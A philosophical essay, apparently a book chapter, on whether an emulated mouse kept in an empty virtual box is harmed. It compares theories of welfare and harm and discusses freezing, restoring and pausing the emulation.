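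On the experience theory, decline could even raise welfare. A mouse with a duller brain might be less bored in the box, so if it had to stay there for good, losing its curiosity would count as an improvement. Many people find that hard to accept, but someone who thinks that only feelings matter can reply that a bored mouse gains nothing from curiosity that makes it suffer.

According to the desire theory, a life goes well when the subject gets what it wants. A mouse in the empty box fares badly by this standard, since mice want shelter and usually company. Experimenters can measure how much an animal wants something by how hard the animal will work to get it, and they could do the same with an emulation.

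It is harder to see how decline frustrates a mouse's desires. A mouse doesn't want to keep its synapses, and it probably has no wishes about its abilities next year. Its desires may also shrink with its brain. A mouse that no longer wanted to explore would have fewer unmet desires, so a desire theorist would have to count it as better off or explain why the lost desire still matters. The case that decline is harmful is much stronger for a human emulation. Most people want to keep their memories and mental abilities, and losing them frustrates that desire whether or not they notice.

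Objective theories hold that some things are good for a subject whatever it feels or wants. Lists for humans usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement. A mouse's list would be shorter and might include exploring, building nests and living with other mice. McMahan (1996) argues in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* that a being's cognitive and emotional capacities set the range of welfare it can reach, and that using a capacity can sometimes be a good in itself.

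On objective theories, a mouse that can no longer learn its way around has lost access to part of a good life, even if it is content. But the box is also bad for a mouse whose brain is unharmed, because it has nowhere to explore. Of the three theories, objective theories most strongly support the claim that decline harms the mouse, but they do not count synapses themselves as goods. If the mouse lost 9% of its connections and could still do everything as well as before, it would have lost nothing on any of the three theories.

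### Nagel's contented infant

The best-known argument that decline can be bad without feeling bad is in Nagel's *Death* (1970). Nagel imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury reduces him to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining desires, so he is free from care. Most people would think this was terrible for him, not only for his family.

Nagel considers the objection that the man was in much the same condition at three months old, and nobody pitied him then. On this view, the adult who might have minded is gone, and the creature that remains needs only a full stomach and a dry nappy. Nagel answers that people can't judge someone's fortunes from his state at one moment. They also have to consider the person he was and the person he could be now. Similarly, he thinks finding out about a betrayal hurts because betrayal is bad, which suggests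 that it was bad before anyone found out.

Fischer (2009), in *Our Stories*, uses the case to argue against the view that only unpleasant experience can make something bad for a person. After the injury, the man has no unpleasant experiences because of it and can no longer have any, but he still seems to have been harmed.

Someone who holds the experience theory can plausibly reply that the injury took away the pleasures of adult life, so the man's life as a whole contains less enjoyment than it would have. The injury is then bad even though his present state isn't unpleasant. To rule this explanation out, we would have to suppose that he is happier in his infant-like state than he would ever have been as an adult. Many people would still pity him, but probably with less confidence. They might also be responding to his family's grief, or to their own fear of such an injury.

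If personal identity depends on memory and character, the adult may not have survived the injury, and the contented infant may be someone new. Nagel could still say that the adult suffered a terrible loss. But if the adult did not survive, we can learn less from the example about decline within one continuing life.

The empty box would impair the mouse far less than the injury impaired Nagel's adult. Rats from bare cages can still learn mazes, though they make more mistakes. Nagel's case supports the claim that unnoticed decline can be bad, but it doesn't show that a small decline is a catastrophe. A mouse also has no career or long-term plans to lose. Its possibilities are real but narrower, and it is less clear than in the human case how much their loss matters.

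### Two accounts of harm

A theory of welfare gives the value of a life. To say whether the box harmed the mouse, one also needs an account of harm. The most common account compares the life the mouse had with the life it would otherwise have had:

harm = welfare without the event − welfare with the event

If the result is positive, the event harmed the mouse. The answer depends on what would have happened instead. The table applies this comparison to the invented numbers, assuming that the mouse recovers over 60 days and has the same later life in every case. It covers the miserable box and one that the mouse finds mildly pleasant, at 0.5 units a day.

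| What the keeper would otherwise have done for the month | Miserable box (−1 a day) | Mildly pleasant box (+0.5 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the mouse in a rich world (+2 a day) | 96 units worse | 51 units worse |
| Pause the mouse (0) | 36 units worse | 9 units better |
| Run it in a harsher box (−2 a day, same decline) | 30 units better | 75 units better |

The mildly pleasant box harms the mouse if the keeper would otherwise have provided a rich world, and benefits it if the keeper would otherwise have paused the mouse, even though the mouse and the box are the same in both cases.

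The philosopher Ben Bradley criticises this account in a 2012 paper that argues for giving up the concept of harm. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if he had received the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though it seems more natural to say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. A keeper who has a rich virtual world ready and never switches it on seems to be in a similar position, except that the mouse depends on its keeper for everything, while Robin can buy his own golf clubs.

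The account also has difficulty with backup causes. Suppose one keeper puts the mouse in the box, but a colleague would have done the same if she had not. The mouse is no worse off than it would have been otherwise, so the account implies that she did not harm it.

Elizabeth Harman avoids these problems by dropping the comparison. On her account, an action harms someone if it causes a state that is bad in itself, such as pain, disease or disability, even if the alternative was no better. Putting the mouse in the miserable box therefore harms it, whatever the colleague would have done. A mouse that could no longer find its food would probably also be in a bad state, but one that had only become a slightly slower learner might not be. Harman's account needs a way to determine which impairments are bad in themselves.

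Bradley also objects to accounts of this kind, because they have trouble counting the loss of a good thing as a harm. A standard example is a Nobel laureate whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. Average intelligence is not a bad state, but she has clearly lost a great deal. An emulated mouse that spent a year in a rich world and then declined to the level of an ordinary laboratory mouse would be in a similar position.

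Both accounts lead to doubtful answers, so Bradley's advice seems sound for emulations. A keeper can describe how the mouse's life went and how it would have gone under each available alternative, then choose the best practical one. The word "harm" adds little to that description, although a court awarding damages would still need some version of it.

### Choosing the baseline

So far, the comparison has been with other things the keeper might have done. People also judge an animal against its own past or against others of its kind, and whether it counts as harmed can depend on which baseline they use, even if they know exactly what happened in the brain.

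The mouse has lost something relative to its snapshot from the first day only if it can no longer do something it could do then. The philosopher Matthew Hanser thinks of harm roughly this way, as the loss of a basic good such as the ability to see. If the box only prevented growth, as it may for much of an adult's visual cortex, then by this baseline it withheld a benefit but took away nothing the mouse had. The mouse seems harmed, however, when compared with a copy that spent the month in a rich world and ended it with better abilities, because the mouse in the box could have had those abilities too.

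McMahan distinguishes a being's level of welfare from its "fortune", which is how well its life is going relative to a suitable standard. A dog has a lower level of welfare than a typical human, but that doesn't make it unfortunate, because it may have an excellent life for a dog. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart reportedly ignored this distinction. If he found his cat asleep in his favourite armchair, he left it there out of pity for its misfortune in being a cat.

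One possible standard is the average life for the species at the time. McMahan rejects it because it would imply that hardly anyone was unfortunate in periods when nearly everyone's life was short and miserable. Similarly, if nearly all laboratory mice live in small cages, that does not show that such a life is good enough for a mouse.

A better version measures a being's condition against how well it could live with the capacities typical of its species. By that standard, an emulated mouse in an empty box is badly off even if every other emulated mouse lives in one. But it is unclear whether an emulated mouse belongs to a species. McMahan notes that biologists define membership by descent, and a program has no parents. One could count the emulation as the same kind of being as the mouse it copies, but that would be choosing a standard rather than stating a biological fact.

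McMahan himself concludes, according to an abstract of the article, that people should judge a being's fortune by the capacities and potential it was born with. He argues on this basis that people born with severe cognitive impairments are not unfortunate in the relevant sense, which other philosophers dispute. By this standard, a mouse that could learn and then lost that ability would be unfortunate. But if a programmer disabled learning before an emulation first ran, one could argue that the emulation never had the potential to learn and so isn't unfortunate. That makes it too easy for programmers to avoid blame by removing an ability early. It would be more reasonable to count the emulation's life as a continuation of the scanned mouse's, in which case it did lose the ability.

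The comparison also needs an upper limit. Nagel observes that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and he finds it very difficult to say how possible an alternative must be before missing it counts as a loss. This is even harder to say for software, because a programmer could perhaps double the mouse's memory or give it a dozen companions with a few lines of code. If every possible improvement counted, every emulation would always be deprived. A sensible limit would be to count only improvements that suit the mouse's existing nature and that its keeper could readily provide, such as company or a maze.

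### Efficient brains and different brains

A mouse with fewer synapses may just have adapted to a simple environment. Synapses use energy, and a living animal that needs to remember little might benefit from having fewer of them. Losing synapses can also be healthy, as it is in human adolescence.

This objection is plausible for living mice but weaker for emulated ones. A living mouse that saves energy can survive on less food. An emulated mouse gains nothing from a smaller network unless its virtual body needs more virtual food to maintain more synapses. Most of the saving would go to whoever pays for the computer. An adaptation can also leave an animal badly prepared for a different environment, so the keeper would need to know whether the mouse can readapt when it leaves the box. "Adaptation" is a fair description if the mouse regains its abilities within a few weeks, but if it never does,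 adapting to the box has left it seriously impaired for life outside.

A smaller brain does not always mean a worse life. Most of the Romanian adoptees had normal abilities as adults despite their smaller brains. *Animus* argues that a brain's function matters morally and its structure does not, whether the brain is made of carbon or silicon. It discusses rats with implants of lab-grown human brain tissue. These rats did no better than other rats on learning tests, so the implants gave no reason to treat them differently.

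This objection rules out measuring welfare by counting synapses, but it doesn't show that structural changes are harmless. If losing connections makes the mouse worse at finding its way or recognising its companions, the loss matters for that reason.

Some changes in function may not be deficits, either. Enriched rats' reliance on landmarks, for instance, is a drawback only in unusual places such as a rotated maze. Elizabeth Barnes argues that having a disabled body makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. She also accepts that causing a disability can be wrong, partly because the change can be painful and disruptive. Likewise, a month of isolation might leave a mouse with a mind that is different but no worse overall, and the month might still have been bad for the mouse.

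A keeper could test the mouse on many tasks in several kinds of world to see whether it has a deficit or is only different. If it did better on some tasks and worse on others, it would be right to call the mouse different. If it did worse on nearly all of them, including those that matter in an ordinary mouse's life, it would be reasonable to call that a deficit.

### Thirty days in the box, three ways

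Suppose a keeper makes three copies of the mouse and runs each alone in the same empty box for 30 simulated days. The first copy has full plasticity. In the second, synapses cannot form, disappear or change strength until the month is over. The third has full plasticity, but on day 30 the keeper discards its state and restarts it from the snapshot taken on day 1. All three then move to a rich world. The table assumes that the mice can feel and that they dislike the box.

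| Test | Plasticity on | Plasticity frozen | Plasticity on, then restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Bad month, and later life may be less enjoyable | Bad month only | Bad month that the mouse will not remember |
| Desires | Wants go unmet, though some may fade | Wants go unmet | Wants go unmet, and the original ones return |
| Objective goods | Little use of its abilities, and some may weaken | Little use of its abilities, and no lasting learning | Little use of its abilities, and anything it learned is gone |
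| Compared with a month in a rich world | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Compared with a month's pause | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| In a bad state after the month | Only if it has lost an important ability | No | No |
| Compared with the snapshot | May be less able | Same | Same |

Freezing and restoring protect the brain, which helps with the last two tests. They do almost nothing for the comparison with a rich world, because they don't give the mouse a good month.

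Freezing has its own drawback, because a frozen mouse cannot form lasting memories. Its condition would be more severe than that of Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953 but could still learn some manual skills. Freezing the mouse for a month would deprive it of little in an empty box, where it would have little to learn, but of much more in a rich world.

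Freezing could also change how the month feels. Animals get used to unpleasant surroundings partly because their synapses change. A mouse with frozen synapses might find the box as distressing on the thirtieth day as on the first. Or it might never become properly bored, because it would keep forgetting how long it had been there. Nobody knows which is more likely, so a keeper should not assume that freezing reduces the mouse's distress.

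If the keeper never unfroze the mouse, the objection would be much stronger. The mouse would have a permanent disability, which is a bad state on Harman's account even in a world full of companions and toys. It would also lose most of what makes a varied world worth having, because freezing protects its brain by stopping later experiences from changing it.

Restoring from a backup removes the damage more thoroughly than any treatment could, but it also erases the emulation's memories of the month. Sandberg, quoted in Live Science, suggests that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which one is destroyed and restored without the memories formed since its last backup. A mouse that spent the month with nothing to do would lose little of value. If it had made friends or learned a maze, moving it to a better environment and letting it recover would usually be preferable, because it could keep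 those memories.

Restoring the mouse does not undo the misery of its month in the box. Suppose the keeper ran the mouse in the box for 30 days, restored it, and repeated this twelve times. After the last restoration, the mouse would remember nothing, and its brain would show no degradation because it would match the first snapshot exactly. But at the invented rate of −1 a day, the mouse would have lived through 360 units of misery.

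Restoring the mouse can make up for any of this only if the restored mouse is the same individual that suffered. *Replication Ethics* (2017) assumes, for simplicity, that emulations preserve personal identity even if several copies of one brain exist. If so, the mouse that suffered in the box also enjoys the rich world afterwards. If each run is a separate individual, the mouse from the box stops existing after 30 bad days and a different mouse enjoys the better life, so the keeper has no way to compensate the one that suffered.

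How bad that ending is depends on more than the amount of life lost. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan argues against measuring the badness of death only by comparing a shorter life with a longer one. That measure implies that the worst time to die is just after beginning to exist, so a 28-week-old fetus would lose more by dying than a teenager does. He has argued elsewhere that the badness of death also depends on how closely memory and intention connect the being with the future it loses. A mouse is probably only weakly connected with its distant future, while a human emulation would have strong connections. During the month, the emulation might also have changed its mind about something important or decided that it did not want anyone to restore it. Overriding that decision would be a serious wrong even if the restored person was healthier and never knew.

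Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that the moral status of emulated brains could differ from ours. He relies on the speculative idea that quantum physics makes a living brain, unlike a program, impossible to copy exactly. This could make deleting an emulation less serious if it has a backup, but the backup would not make a month in an impoverished environment any less unpleasant for an emulation that could feel it.

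A keeper who can offer only the empty box could simply pause the mouse. Nagel thinks it would be inappropriate to pity people who had been frozen and later revived if they lost none of their conscious lifespan. A living mouse could not make up a lost month, which is about 4% of its life, but an emulation could still have all its remaining days after a pause. While paused, it would not be lonely and its brain would not decline. But if nobody ever restarted it, it would lose the rest of its life, so pausing is a good solution only if someone is likely to provide a better world.
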